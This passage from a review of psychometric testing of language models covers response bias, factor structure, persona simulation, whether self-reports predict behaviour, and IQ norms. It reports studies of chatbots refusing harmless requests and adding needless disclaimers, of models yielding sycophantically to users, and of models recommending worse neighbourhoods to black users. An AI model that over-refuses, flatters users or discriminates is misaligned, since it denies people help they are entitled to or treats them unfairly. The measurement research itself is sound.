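where B is the standard deviation of the real differences between respondents and N is the standard deviation caused by wording and order. Suppose N is 0.3. Among simulated people whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, reliability is 0.92. Among the default personas of several chatbots, whose scores might have a standard deviation of only 0.2, it is 0.31. The same questionnaire could then easily distinguish a prompted introvert from a prompted extravert, but would be a poor way to decide which of two chatbots is more agreeable.

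### Default and prompted personas

Models' default personas seem to differ. On TRAIT, which has enough questions to detect small differences, GPT-4 scored significantly higher on agreeableness than GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues found that post-training increased agreeableness and conscientiousness and reduced extraversion and openness. Post-training also limited the characters a prompt could produce, and the prompts they tried did not bring out high psychopathy or low conscientiousness.

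*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) shows, using a clinical questionnaire, that a persona set by a prompt can produce very stable scores. Without a persona, the models' scores covered almost the whole scale. When the models played patients from published cases, their scores hardly varied across 50 separate conversations, and 30% of the combinations of item and condition got the same answer every time. But the simulated patients scored too high compared with the published results, so the stable scores were not accurate.

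A model's questionnaire scores can also stay almost the same while its persona weakens. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the self-ratings of models with a strongly marked persona changed by an average of 0.2 points between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation. Observer ratings of the same persona fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points over those turns, depending on how the prompt described the persona.

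## Statistical checks on what questionnaire scores measure

In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, models' scores for different traits tended to rise and fall together, so a questionnaire with five scores may be measuring fewer than five things. Psychologists check this with factor analysis.

### Factor analysis with four items

Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations between many items with a few underlying variables, called factors. With two factors, it treats each answer as

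answer = average answer + loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + error

A loading measures how strongly an item is connected to a factor. If every item and factor has a standard deviation of 1 and the factors are independent, a loading is the correlation between the item and the factor. We get the correlation between two items by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products.

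Here are invented loadings for a test with two items on extraversion and two on agreeableness:

| Item | People, factor 1 | People, factor 2 | Chatbots, only factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am talkative | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| I am quiet | −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| I am kind | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| I am rude | 0 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

In people, "talkative" and "quiet" correlate at −0.64, while "talkative" and "kind" are unrelated. In the chatbots, every pair of items correlates at 0.49, including "talkative" and "quiet". One factor is enough to explain this, and it looks like a general tendency to agree. It can't be extraversion, because chatbots that score high on it agree with both "talkative" and "quiet".

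This test lacks measurement invariance, so we can't compare a chatbot's extraversion score with a person's. In factor analysis, invariance requires at least the same loadings in both populations. A stricter form also requires that people and chatbots with the same trait level give the same answers on average.

An exploratory factor analysis estimates all the loadings from the data. A confirmatory analysis sets some of them to zero in advance, such as the loading of "I am kind" on extraversion, and measures how well the remaining loadings can reproduce the observed correlations. One common index of fit, the CFI, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

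### Agreement with opposite statements

Sühr and colleagues ran these checks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They first gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without assigning them a persona, and compared the answers with those of just over a million people who had taken it online. For each respondent, they scored the items as usual and subtracted the average for the reverse-keyed items from the average for the regular ones. The gap is about 0 for a consistent respondent and can reach 4.

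People averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored 1.5. The two higher scores differed significantly from the human distribution (p < .005). GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Each model then answered the 60-item BFI-2 as 100 different personas. In human data, each trait's items load on a separate factor, with regular and reverse-keyed items at opposite ends. No model produced this pattern, whether it answered each item in a new conversation or all of them in one. GPT-4 came closest, partially separating regular from reverse-keyed items.

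In the confirmatory analysis, Sühr and colleagues first fitted one factor to each trait separately. The average CFI was 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.79 for people, so the model fitted neither well. They then divided each trait into three components, as the test's designers do. Extraversion, for example, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy level. The CFI rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Yet Cronbach's alpha was higher for the language models, at 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, than for people, at 0.87. Alpha measures reliability only if the assumed factor structure is right, so a high value can't make up for a poor fit.

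The personas may partly explain the missing factors. One described a vegan who practises yoga daily, works in marketing and meditates a lot, which is little indication of how talkative or organised this person is. A fairer test would use personas that differ on all five traits, as real respondents do. This objection does not apply to the first experiment, where the models had no persona and still agreed with opposite statements.

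Even a good match with the human factors can arise by chance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, using four questionnaires about work. On a 17-item engagement questionnaire, which has three factors, the similarity between the models' loadings and people's averaged 0.859, where 1 is a perfect match. But the average similarity expected by chance was 0.764, and only 27 of 37 models did significantly better than chance. On all four questionnaires, the share of the items' common variance explained by a single general factor was also too high in the models, exceeding the human share by 0.08 to 0.12.

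### Separating a trait from a response bias

The most detailed study of response bias in these tests is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They describe each answer with the equation

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale, and e is random error. The sign k is +1 for a regular item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction.

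Let F be a respondent's average answer to the regular items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversal of scores. If there are enough items for the errors to cancel out,

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives the two estimates

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

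Suppose a model takes a conscientiousness test on a scale from 1 to 5, and its average answer is F = 4.0 on the regular items and R = 3.8 on the reverse-keyed items. Its estimated trait level is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1, almost exactly neutral, and its bias is 3.9 − 3 = 0.9. A researcher who used only the regular items would report a score of 4.0 and call the model conscientious. The reverse-keyed items alone would give 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which would suggest a rather careless model. A researcher could get any score between the two by choosing the mix of items.

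These estimates concern one model. To find out whether models differ from each other mainly in trait or in bias, Meyer and colleagues calculate the correlation ρ between F and R across models. If the models differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F will have a low R, and ρ will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R will rise together. When trait and bias are independent and the errors are negligible,

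ρ = (variance of bias − variance of trait) / (variance of bias + variance of trait)

The share of the variation that comes from bias is then (1 + ρ)/2. It is 0 when ρ is −1, one half when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1.

### Results from 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item Big Five inventory to 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. All were instruction-tuned. They presented each item in a new conversation, at a sampling temperature of zero. The human data came from 20,993 people. The table gives the correlation between F and R for each trait.

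| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| People | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, but only 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the calculated share for models is still roughly 78% to 87%.

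Larger open models were not reliably less biased. The correlation between bias size and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones, and the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The typical proprietary model was about as biased as the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

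Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average human respondent, and even the proprietary models look clearly worse on this comparison. They average the human answers to remove random error, but averaging thousands of people also cancels out real biases in opposite directions, since some people tend to agree and others to disagree. The comparison with typical individuals seems fairer, and the best models do reasonably well on it.

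### How a biased test can look reliable

Reliability measures such as alpha rise when items correlate with each other, whatever the reason. On a ten-item test where respondents differ only in their tendency to agree, the raw answers to any two items might have a correlation of 0.6. If all ten items are keyed in the same direction, alpha is 0.94, which looks excellent. If five are reverse-keyed, the scorer reverses those answers, so 25 of the 45 pairs of items now have a correlation of −0.6, and alpha falls to about −1.7. If the answers instead reflected a real trait, alpha could be 0.94 on both versions of the test.

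Meyer and colleagues looked for this pattern in 29 scales and tasks, which were the five Big Five scales and 24 measures from a study of people's willingness to take risks. The share of reverse-keyed items ranged from zero to half. In the models, the average correlation between items fell as this share rose (r = −0.95). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, while items on balanced tests were almost unrelated. In people, the relationship was weaker (r = −0.41), and answers to balanced tests were still consistent with one another.

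The result did not depend much on the procedure. The researchers gave the tests in ten ways, varying whether the model could see earlier items, how they read its answer and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and it was similar in smaller and larger models. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation hardly changed the results for the Big Five, so the problem was not that models misread negated statements.

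Tasks that have models make choices instead of describing themselves can have the same fault as questionnaires. If the riskier of two lotteries is always option B, a model that is biased toward answering B will appear to prefer risk. Making option A the riskier one in half of the problems is equivalent to reverse-keying. In tasks balanced this way, the models' choices were no more consistent than their questionnaire answers, and alpha for one task was −0.52.

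Only three of the 29 tests were behavioural tasks, so there is less evidence from choices than from questionnaires. In one of these tasks, the position of the risky option depended on whether the lotteries offered gains or losses. Many people avoid risks when they can gain but take them when they can lose. A model that did the same could choose the same letter throughout, and its attitude to risk would look like a preference for that letter in the analysis.

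### What the bias estimate may include

Meyer and colleagues doubt that training on human approval explains the bias, because a model trained to please should tend to agree, and the models they tested were biased in both directions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models strongly favoured "yes" on yes-or-no questions and others "no". Meyer and colleagues' equations count higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism as changes in the trait, so they would not detect a wish to look good as response bias. Their study included no base models, so it can't show whether the bias was already there before post-training.

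The equations also count any answer that does not fit the trait as bias, even if the answer is reasonable. Two of the neuroticism items are "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A system without emotions could reasonably reject both. If it answers 1 to all such items, its estimated trait level is 3 and its bias is −2, even though its answers depend on what the items say. Meyer and colleagues themselves point out that items like "I like to go to parties" presuppose a body or a will. However, the lack of emotions, a body or a will can't explain why some models agree with opposite statements, or why they choose a lottery because of its label.

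The paper lists several other limits. Its equation leaves out habits such as choosing the middle of the scale, so a model that always answers 3 would appear neutral and free of bias. The tests covered only personality and risk, and the ten proprietary models were too few to draw separate conclusions about them. The study also treated each model as one respondent, in its default state.

### Four traits that merge into one

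Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Personality Without Persons?*, using four to five times as many models. They first checked whether the items of five Big Five inventories were suitable for language models. The original items were not, but versions adapted for models could be. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. The five factors also did not appear separately, because four of the traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them.

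A bias towards agreement could produce such a merger if most of the items were keyed in the same direction, and so could a general tendency to give socially desirable answers. The sign of the correlations would help to tell them apart, because agreement bias raises neuroticism scores along with those for the other traits, while socially desirable answering lowers them. The study's comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions gives some support to the second explanation, since tuning moved the scores towards desirable traits.

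Zierahn and colleagues conclude that a model's Big Five scores do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. They had already argued in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026) that models' test answers do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

Models may differ in stable ways, but not along the Big Five. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that vary between chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. There were 240 direct statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 items that described a scenario. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times.

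The direct statements produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs and found almost identical loadings, with a similarity of at least 0.957. None of the factors was significantly related to a Big Five trait after correction for the number of comparisons. But the confirmatory fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.646. Even the results of a test written for models can depend heavily on the form of its questions. The direct statements and the scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07.

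### A disposition that models share

A defender of personality tests can reply that small differences between models do not show that models lack a personality. Language models learn from similar text, and their developers train them to be similar kinds of assistant, so they could all have the same stable disposition. Similarly, healthy people have almost the same body temperature. An imprecise thermometer may be useless for ranking them, but the average of enough readings will still show that they are all close to 37 °C.

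This is a sound objection to reading too much into the 3% or the share of variation due to bias. Suppose every model in a study had a true agreeableness of 4.3 and a bias of no more than 0.05 in either direction. Because the trait would not vary, bias would account for 100% of the variation between models, even though each model would be clearly agreeable and almost unbiased.

To support the claim of a shared disposition, models would have to agree with the regular items and disagree with the reverse-keyed ones. Most of the models in Meyer and colleagues' study did not clearly do this. Their estimated trait levels were close to the midpoint on all five traits, as we would expect if an item's content had little effect on the answer. The reply is therefore more promising for the best commercial models than for models in general.

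Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, most of them recent commercial ones, five times each in Chinese and in English. On average, the models scored above the midpoint on traits such as agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and below it on dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulses. Models that have learned what a good assistant should say about itself could produce this pattern, and a questionnaire can't be used to distinguish them from models with a disposition to be good. A tendency to agree with everything could not produce the pattern by itself.

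The nine models also differed on 19 of 20 dimensions. Kimi-K2, for example, scored highest on dominance, while two versions of Claude had almost the same profile. The profiles were stable enough over the five repetitions for Shao and colleagues to identify a model from its profile. But a response bias can be just as stable. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias kept its direction and size within the same kind of test, so repeating a questionnaire will reproduce the bias along with any trait.

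Refusals and other unusable answers make the profiles harder to interpret. They made up 13% of all answers and 38% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. They were most common for extraversion on one questionnaire, at 36%, and rare for items about dominance or cruelty. This fits the suspicion that many personality items do not apply to a language model.

There is better evidence that models have individual characteristics, though it does not come from personality tests. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are. They divided each rating into parts:

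rating = overall average + effect of the word + bias of the model + the model's own view of the word + noise

Suppose the overall average rating is 5, models rate "thunder" 2 points higher than that, and one model rates everything 0.5 points higher than the others do. We would expect that model to rate "thunder" at 7.5. If it keeps answering 9, the extra 1.5 points are specific to how that model rates that word.

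These model-specific rating patterns accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. Patterns the models shared accounted for 32.1%. A model's deviations on one quality also helped predict its deviations on the others, so models differ in ways that response bias can't explain. But rating "thunder" as exciting is very different from having an excitable personality, and it is still unknown whether these differences matter for anything other than rating words.

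### Variation between personas

The positive results of Serapio-García and colleagues are consistent with this, because they come from differences between personas within one model. A bias that is the same for every persona does not affect those differences. If the model with a bias of 0.9 plays two characters with trait levels of 2 and 4, the first gives F = 2.9 and R = 4.9, and the second gives F = 4.9 and R = 2.9. The two averages move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the estimated share of bias is zero. The test distinguishes the characters perfectly, although every answer is 0.9 too high.

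Persona studies may mostly measure what a model has learned about people. According to *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B organises personality traits in much the same way as millions of people's impressions of one another. A model with this knowledge can infer that a talkative character probably also likes company. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people on one questionnaire and had them predict the same people's answers on six others. The predictions reproduced the human correlations between questionnaires but exaggerated them, even after a correction for measurement error.

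This could be why different traits overlap in simulated people. If a model exaggerates the slight tendency of agreeable people to be conscientious, the two traits will be too closely linked in its characters.

Differences between personas can also be smaller than the effects of formatting. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave five personas to each of 13 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. They tested every combination of five equivalent versions of the persona's wording, the instructions, the items and the symbols for the options. On a Big Five questionnaire, switching between two prompts with the same meaning typically moved a model's answers by half a point to one point on the five-point scale. Changing the instructions or the symbols, for instance from 1–5 to A–E, usually had a larger effect than paraphrasing the persona or the item.

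For many items, these superficial changes together explained more of the variation than the persona did. The persona mattered more in larger models, but some items failed this check even at 14 billion parameters. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may have said too little about the traits, and that a description such as "extremely talkative" would probably have had a stronger effect. They suggest, but have not yet tried, averaging each persona's answers over all versions of the prompt, which should remove much of the format's influence, and then comparing the averages with real people's answers.

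## Whether a model's answers about itself predict what it does

A questionnaire can fail the statistical checks on its structure and still be useful if its scores predict how a model will behave. Psychologists use the term "predictive validity" for how well test scores predict behaviour that researchers measure separately. It matters most to people who have to rely on a model. For example, a hospital that wants a cautious chatbot needs to know whether a model that scores high for caution will give patients more cautious answers.

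Even in people, self-reports predict behaviour only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about .20. People's intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about .47. If both variables follow a bell curve, a correlation of .20 means that someone above average on the trait has a 56% chance of being above average on the behaviour too. For .47, the chance is 66%.

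Researchers can test whether self-ratings predict behavior across models or within a single model. Comparisons across models matter to someone choosing between two chatbots, who needs scores that rank them correctly. A within-model study varies the prompt or the sampling temperature and checks whether the model acts more cautiously in the settings where it rates itself as more cautious. The two kinds of study can give different results, because a prompt might raise both self-rated and actual caution in every model even if the models that rate themselves as most cautious are the most reckless.

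### Broad traits and particular tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave a Big Five inventory and a self-control questionnaire to 12 instruction-tuned models, from a small Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models also did four tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model was told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, and it chose how many of 32 cards to turn over. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had the model answer a moral dilemma, then presented the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion. To measure honesty, they asked factual questions, half of them about made-up entities, and had the model state its confidence twice. The last task used Bai and colleagues' adaptation of the Implicit Association Test for language models, in which the model paired names typical of White or Black people with words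 such as "good" and "bad".

Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would suggest, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some of the links may be real, since we would expect only about 5% to be significant if traits and behaviour were unrelated. But a trait score doesn't help us predict behaviour if we have to measure the behaviour first to find out which way the link runs.

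Larger models did somewhat better. Among all links, significant or not, the share in the human direction was 43% to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B's share was reliably above 50%, and with 12 models, the chance that at least one would pass that test by luck is roughly one in four.

Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable, using three versions of the persona. They then tested how well a model's questionnaire answers and behaviour predicted whether it had received this instruction. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received it by between 37 and 81. The same increase in sycophancy, the behavioural measure, multiplied those odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. A self-control persona likewise changed the questionnaire scores but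 not the number of cards the models turned over.

Agreeable people don't necessarily change their minds about moral dilemmas, so sycophancy may be a demanding test of an agreeable persona. Traits induced in another way can also affect a model's choices. In the steering experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the activations towards altruism made the model give away more money.

### Asking about the task itself

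Kocielnik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the Big Five was the wrong instrument. They instead used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it, and that this intention depends on a person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over it. A typical item is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

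They gave such questionnaires to 11 models, along with versions of the same four tasks. Each task had two questionnaires about opposing policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring to others when uncertain. Combining these with 27 settings for temperature, random seed and system prompt gave 54 observations per model and task. They correlated each model's endorsement of a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy, once with the questionnaire and task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations.

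| Task | Questionnaire measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Within a single conversation, the average over the first three tasks was 0.40, close to the figure for human intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.07 on the same tasks. Asking about the specific behaviour therefore predicted it much better than asking about traits, as long as the model's answers were still in the conversation.

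In the sycophancy test, models that had just answered a questionnaire about independent judgement almost never gave in to the user. When the test took place in a separate conversation, several of the same models gave in between 75% and 100% of the time. The questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. A safety test that asked about sycophancy and then measured it in the same conversation would make these models look far less sycophantic than they are.

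The correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour stayed reliably positive across separate conversations only in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, at about 0.65 each. In Qwen3-235B, the exception in the earlier study, it fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models one of 30 detailed characters to play made their questionnaire answers more consistent between conversations but did not restore the correlation in any model that had lost it.

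The result for honesty is the most promising, since most of the correlation remained. Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional, partly because the two honesty policies, stating calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are not really opposites.

They interpret the negative correlation for implicit bias as a sign that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias show more of it, as sometimes happens in people. However, their scoring could produce this result even if a model's behaviour never changed. Suppose a model makes stereotyped pairings 80% of the time in every setting, and it endorses a policy of judging without bias and rejects one of going by intuition. Its behaviour then fits the policy it endorses 20% of the time and the one it rejects 80% of the time, which gives a negative correlation. The researchers report that the correlation held in a check using the raw bias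 scores, but they pooled all the models in that check, so differences between models could have contributed.

Regardless of this correlation, most of the models scored between about 0.5 and 1 on the association test, where 0 means no preference and 1 is the strongest possible stereotype. So a model can have strongly stereotyped associations even when its answers state an intention to be unbiased. But as with word embeddings, these associations do not show that a model would treat people unfairly.

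### A questionnaire about chatbots' habits

Contreras tested whether differences between models' answers to the questionnaire written for chatbots predict differences in what the models do. Each of the 25 models responded five times to each of 20 ordinary requests, such as one for restaurant recommendations that left room for strong opinions. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 responses on the questionnaire's five factors, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across models.

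| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Noise in the ratings can explain only part of this weak agreement. Even a perfect questionnaire can't correlate with a set of ratings more strongly than the square root of their reliability. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62, so the correlation could have been as high as 0.79, but it was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than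 average.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Its ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits the correlation to 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that limit. But the interval around the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-rated verbosity had almost no relation to the number of words the models wrote (r = 0.12).

The results for responsiveness give researchers reason to be careful about using language models as raters. A researcher who used only the models' ratings would have concluded that self-reports predict responsiveness fairly well, but when people rated the same kind of responses, their ratings had little correlation with the self-reports. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant (p = .04), and Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the finding needs replication.

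### Whether closer matching closes the gap

Studies by Contreras and by Kocielnik and colleagues, both from June 2026, suggest that, for most behaviour, a model's answers in one conversation are a poor guide to what it does in another. The studies seem to disagree about how much it helps to ask about the specific behaviour being tested. In the card game and the tests of sycophancy and honesty, doing so raised the correlation from almost zero to 0.40. Contreras also asked about the specific behaviour but found almost no correlation. The average correlation was still only 0.01 when the analysis used just the four requests written for each factor, though this left few ratings per model.

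Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare only results from separate conversations, which Contreras used throughout. The sycophancy questionnaire closely matched its task but still did not predict behavior across conversations. The remaining difference may come from how specific the questions were. Contreras's items describe general habits, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", rather than what the model intends to do with a particular request. None of the five factors corresponds to honesty about confidence, where closer matching seemed to work best.

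Researchers also disagree about whether self-reports can be used to rank models. Kocielnik and colleagues say that differences between models' self-reports correlated with differences in their behaviour, and that self-reports could therefore help people choose a model. Contreras's results contradict this for at least four of the five habits. They are better evidence because they cover more than twice as many models and include human ratings. Still, Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.40. A direct test would be to ask the same models what they intend to do with each of Contreras's requests, and then present the requests in new conversations.

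### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Most of the tasks so far came from the laboratory or from requests that a researcher wrote to bring out a habit. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) chose tasks closer to decisions that affect people. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. One item in the sexism test is "Women are too easily offended".

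The tests were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as 144 human participants did. Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism test, and Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism test. The scores were still related to each other much as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism (r = 0.47). A researcher might have concluded from these results alone that the tests were valid.

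Jung and colleagues then compared the scores of 16 models with their behaviour. To test for racism, they had each model recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in saying they were white or black. They rated each neighbourhood by summing seven standardised indicators, including income, poverty and unemployment, and subtracted the average rating of neighbourhoods recommended to black users from the average for white users. The difference was almost zero for Gemma 3 1B and 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B, an average of nearly half a standard deviation per indicator.

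Models with lower scores on the racism test tended to recommend worse neighbourhoods to black users. Within model families, larger models generally had lower test scores and bigger differences in their recommendations. Larger models may have learned to reject racist statements and also learned which neighbourhoods are associated with which groups. A very small model may treat users alike because it picks neighbourhoods almost at random. This would explain the negative correlation, but it would not make the test any more useful to someone deciding whether to use a large model for housing advice.

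For sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women with the same ages and occupations, then counted words from lists that earlier research had linked to gender stereotypes. Suppose words such as "warm" and "caring" make up 3% of the letters for women and 2% of those for men. The odds ratio is (0.03/0.97) ÷ (0.02/0.98), or about 1.5, where 1 means no difference. The researchers averaged this ratio over five lists to score each model's letters. Here too, models with lower scores for sexism on the test tended to use more stereotyped language.

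A flaw in the word lists makes this result less convincing. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman gets a higher count than an otherwise identical letter about a man. Differences between models may partly reflect how often their letters use pronouns.

In the test of moral values, the models gave advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues about an event from which the boss has deliberately excluded them. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured a value such as respect for authority. The correlations with the questionnaire were weakly positive or negative for all five values. But as with reliability among chatbots' default personas, the models differed too little for a strong correlation to be likely. Their scores for fairness ranged only from 0.59 to 0.71, and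 repeated runs of a single model often varied by several hundredths. The samples are also small. With 16 models, even a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with no relationship.

The housing results are the most informative of the three, because the models differed widely and consistently. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or black people trigger safeguards that a request for a letter or a flat does not. If so, a low score on a test that uses such statements may mainly show that developers trained the model to reject them. To test for discrimination, researchers would then need to give the model the same decision twice, changing only the person's race or sex, and also vary the order of the options.

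### What conversation logs could add

Even realistic tasks leave out much of what happens when people use a chatbot. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that their tasks used single prompts, whereas real conversations have many turns and may involve tools and retrieved documents. Logs of real conversations include all of this and are the most direct evidence of how often users receive a certain kind of answer. They also don't depend on the model's description of itself.

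Inferring a disposition from logs is harder, because users choose what to talk about. Suppose two models both warn about risks in 40% of medical conversations and 5% of programming conversations. If half of the first model's conversations are medical and the rest are about programming, it gives warnings in 22.5% of them. If a tenth of the second model's conversations are medical and the rest are about programming, it gives warnings in 8.5%. The second model looks less cautious, although both behave the same way on each topic. Comparing conversations on the same topic would help, and giving both models the same logged requests would be better still.

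The values in an answer may also come from the user. A model that helps someone write a tribute to a retiring colleague will praise loyalty whether or not it would recommend loyalty in a dilemma. To separate the model's values from the user's, researchers could look at cases where the model objects to a request or raises a consideration the user hasn't mentioned.

Labelling the answers is a further problem. People can read only a small sample of a large collection, so researchers would probably have a language model label the rest. In Contreras's study, model ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Labels for more abstract qualities could have similar distortions that are harder to notice, so people would have to check a sample of them.

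An average over many conversations can obscure how much a model's behaviour depends on context. A model that gives in to users in half of its logged disagreements might do so half the time in every kind of conversation, or it might always give in unless earlier text in the conversation mentions independent judgement.

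## Intelligence tests and general ability scores

A model describes itself on a personality questionnaire, but the questions on an intelligence test have correct answers, so it can't raise its score by describing itself favorably. An IQ also compares the person who took the test with other people.

### What an IQ means

An IQ test consists of a set of questions and a database of earlier results, as MIT Technology Review (2015) explains, and its designers have to build a separate database for each age group. The people in the database are called the norm group. To score a new result, a psychologist works out how many standard deviations it lies above or below the average for that age. If this number is z,

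IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose 30-year-olds get 40 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A 30-year-old who gets 56 right has a z-score of 2 and an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people that age. If 70-year-olds average 32 with the same standard deviation, a 70-year-old who also gets 56 right has an IQ of 145. An IQ therefore ranks a person within a norm group and has no meaning without that group.

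The rank is useful because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of such tests. Factor analysis of such results usually finds one large factor related to all the tests, which accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance. Psychologists call it the general factor, or g.

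These correlations let us predict one score from another. If vocabulary and puzzle scores correlate at 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above average on vocabulary will score about one above average on puzzles. On an IQ scale, someone who scores 130 on vocabulary should score around 115 on puzzles.

An IQ score can predict a person's other abilities because abilities correlate among people. That correlation gives no basis for making the same prediction about a machine. A pocket calculator would outscore everyone in the norm group on a test of long multiplication, but it can't define a single word. We can convert its result into an IQ, but that IQ would only measure how well it multiplies compared with people.

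### A simple program that passed

Sanghi and Dowe (2003) demonstrated the problem in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. Their program had about 960 lines of code and identified question types by keyword. Given a series such as 7, 10, 13, 16, it checked a few common rules and answered 19. For questions about missing parts of words, it searched a word list. It could not handle pictures or most other types of question, so they gave it the score that random guessing would earn on those. They also had to reformat most of the questions by hand.

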